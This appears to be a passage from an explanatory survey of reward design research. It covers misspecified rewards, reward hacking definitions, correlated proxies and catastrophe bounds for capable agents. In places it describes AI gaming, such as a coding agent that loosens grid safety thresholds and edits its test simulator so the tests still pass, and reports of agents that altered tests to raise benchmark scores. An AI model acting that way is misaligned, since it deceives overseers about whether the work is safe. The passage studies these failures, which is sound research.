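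The tests used random maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In one test, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but on lava one reported a target and the other reported grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors confirmed. The cautious robot also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no specific signal for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find weights on the raw measurements that reproduced behaviour based on the labels, and work out how uncertain those weights were.

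A robot that plans cautiously also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method must solve a planning problem for the rewards it considers, and it works well only if some weighted sum of the features is close to the true objective.

The experiments with human designers are mixed evidence for the method's model of mistakes. Booth and colleagues think their results support it, since many participants' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others, as the method predicts. But the formula treats mistakes as random, whereas most participants made the same one.

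Rewards for bounded agents cause a further difficulty because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expected a nearly optimal agent. Suppose a far-sighted robot receives the corridor reward, which gives 0.1 for every step forward, and considers two possible objectives, one that values delivery at 2 and one that values pacing beside the door at 2. The designer could instead have left out the reward for stepping forward.

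- If the robot assumes that the designer expected a far-sighted agent, it predicts pacing with the payment and delivery without it. With β at 1 and no initial preference, it gives an 88% probability to the objective of pacing.
- If the robot knows that the reward was for a planner that looks one step ahead, it predicts delivery with the payment and aimless wandering without it. It then gives about 64% to the objective of delivery.

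So the robot can interpret a shaped reward correctly only if it knows which limits the designer assumed the agent had. The general definition of the problem allows any model of the agent, but someone has to supply the right one.

Designers can also choose rewards that tolerate small errors in their model of the agent. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) consider a network defender who makes decoys more attractive to an attacker. If the real server is worth 5 to the attacker and a decoy is worth 3, adding 2 to the decoy creates a tie, and the attacker may still choose the server. Adding 2.5 leaves room for a slight misjudgement by either side. The paper proves that such a margin exists if the defender can get the best result without spending the whole budget. However, the method starts by assuming that the agent plans perfectly, then allows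 for shortfalls. The corridor reward instead fails when the agent plans better than the designer expected.

### Which goals a reward can express

A designer may also have a goal that no reward can express. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising a sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which this hypothesis holds.

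They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: a preference between two gambles stays the same when each is mixed with the same third one.
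- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A designer breaks the last condition if they would accept no risk of a crash, however small, to make a driverless car arrive a minute early. For this designer, arriving on time is better than any gamble between a crash and an early arrival that carries some chance of a crash, but worse than arriving early for certain, so no gamble between the two is exactly as good as arriving on time.

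Preferences that meet these four conditions give every history h a value u(h), and the reward for a step can be the change in that value. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which a bounded agent or designer may be unable to remember. A fifth condition ensures that the reward depends only on the latest step:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here t · h is the history h with the step t placed before it, and the discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, can vary from step to step. The condition requires that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), which can shrink the difference but not reverse it.

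Suppose a cleaning robot should visit the kitchen exactly once. A history with one visit has value 1, and a history with none has value 0. Adding a kitchen visit to the start of each history reverses their order, because the first now has two visits and the second has one. This would require γ(t) to be −1, so no reward based on the latest step alone can express the goal. If the robot's observations include a count of its visits, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the first visit and −1 for the second.

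Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where the designer has the preferences and another agent learns. They prove that a suitable reward exists, but this doesn't guarantee that the designer will find it or that a bounded agent will learn well from it.

### When optimising one reward can harm another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a reward is safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

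$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, an agent can't improve on one reward by doing worse on the other.

Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the designer. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the other two are worth more to the designer. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a set of rooms that is worth less to the designer, though it is indifferent to whether the kitchen gets cleaned.

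This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the designer's reward but is worth 1 to the designer. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both rewards, so switching to it raises the designer's reward but lowers the value to the designer. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are possible, two rewards are safe from hacking only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the designer's reward does not help. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, however, some pair of rewards is safe without meeting either condition.

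Potential-based shaping passes this test because it preserves the order of all policies. A novelty or progress bonus that changes the order fails, even if the agent never finds the policies on which the two rewards conflict. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies that the agent is unlikely to find. For an agent learning to wash dishes, these include a policy that solves climate change, which would greatly please the designer but earn little reward.

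Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser standard. They start from a reference policy, such as the one an agent has before training, and require the reward to correlate with the objective under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the reward achieves a lower objective return than the reference policy. For example, if a robot delivers 60% of its parcels before training, delivering fewer afterwards counts as hacking, but delivering 70% does not, even if 100% was possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this standard and proves that its repaired rewards meet the standard under its assumptions.

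A correlation measured before training can mislead because training changes which situations the agent meets. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right in 999 of 1,000 equally common situations and 10 too high in the remaining one. Its average error is 0.01, but an agent that can reach that one situation at will collects 10 in unearned reward each time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. However, an error that looks low on the data may not be low enough.

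Hackable rewards often cause trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and observed reward hacking in five. In some of the experiments Skalse and colleagues review, the objective return first rose with the reward, then suddenly collapsed while the reward kept rising. A designer who stopped testing before the collapse would conclude that the reward is safe.

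### Misspecified objectives and capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this danger grows with the agent's capability. They study consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about, and assume the designer fixes the reward in advance.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for having fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. They compare this to recent reports of coding agents that modified tests to improve their benchmark scores. The risk comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would probably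 not get a single change accepted.

One definition of catastrophe uses two agents as reference points. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does little harm. The second knows exactly how the world works but maximises an arbitrary reward, and may rearrange everything people care about. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the performance of these two agents.

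They then prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe reward must contain:

$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right]$$

The number v, which describes how well an agent does by maximising an arbitrary reward, is the average value to the designer plus half the standard deviation. The number p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The bound grows as p shrinks because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. The reward therefore has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be achievable.

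If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The bracket would be that large only if safe outcomes were so rare that picking one out took terabytes.

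The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives the agent no information about any other. A second version groups similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. However, if the agent can always bring about some outcome in one of the groups, such as leaving the grid as it is, then p is 1 and only the bracket remains. The result is therefore more convincing as an account of how capable agents could cause harm than as an estimate of how much information would prevent it.

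The theorem doesn't cover designers who adjust the reward after testing it in the actual environment, as in the optimal reward problem. Testing can rule out many bad rewards, but it shows only how the tested agent behaves. In the corridor, a reward that would have passed every test with agents that look one or two steps ahead fails with an agent that looks three steps ahead.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It applies to an agent that maximises its reward minus a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy. Under mild conditions, even a reward with very little information about the designer's wishes can make the agent more useful than the starting policy, provided the penalty is strong enough. Developers already limit agents in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training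 early. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the penalty should be, and a stronger penalty also further limits what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents keep learning what the designer wants while they act, and ask when they are unsure.
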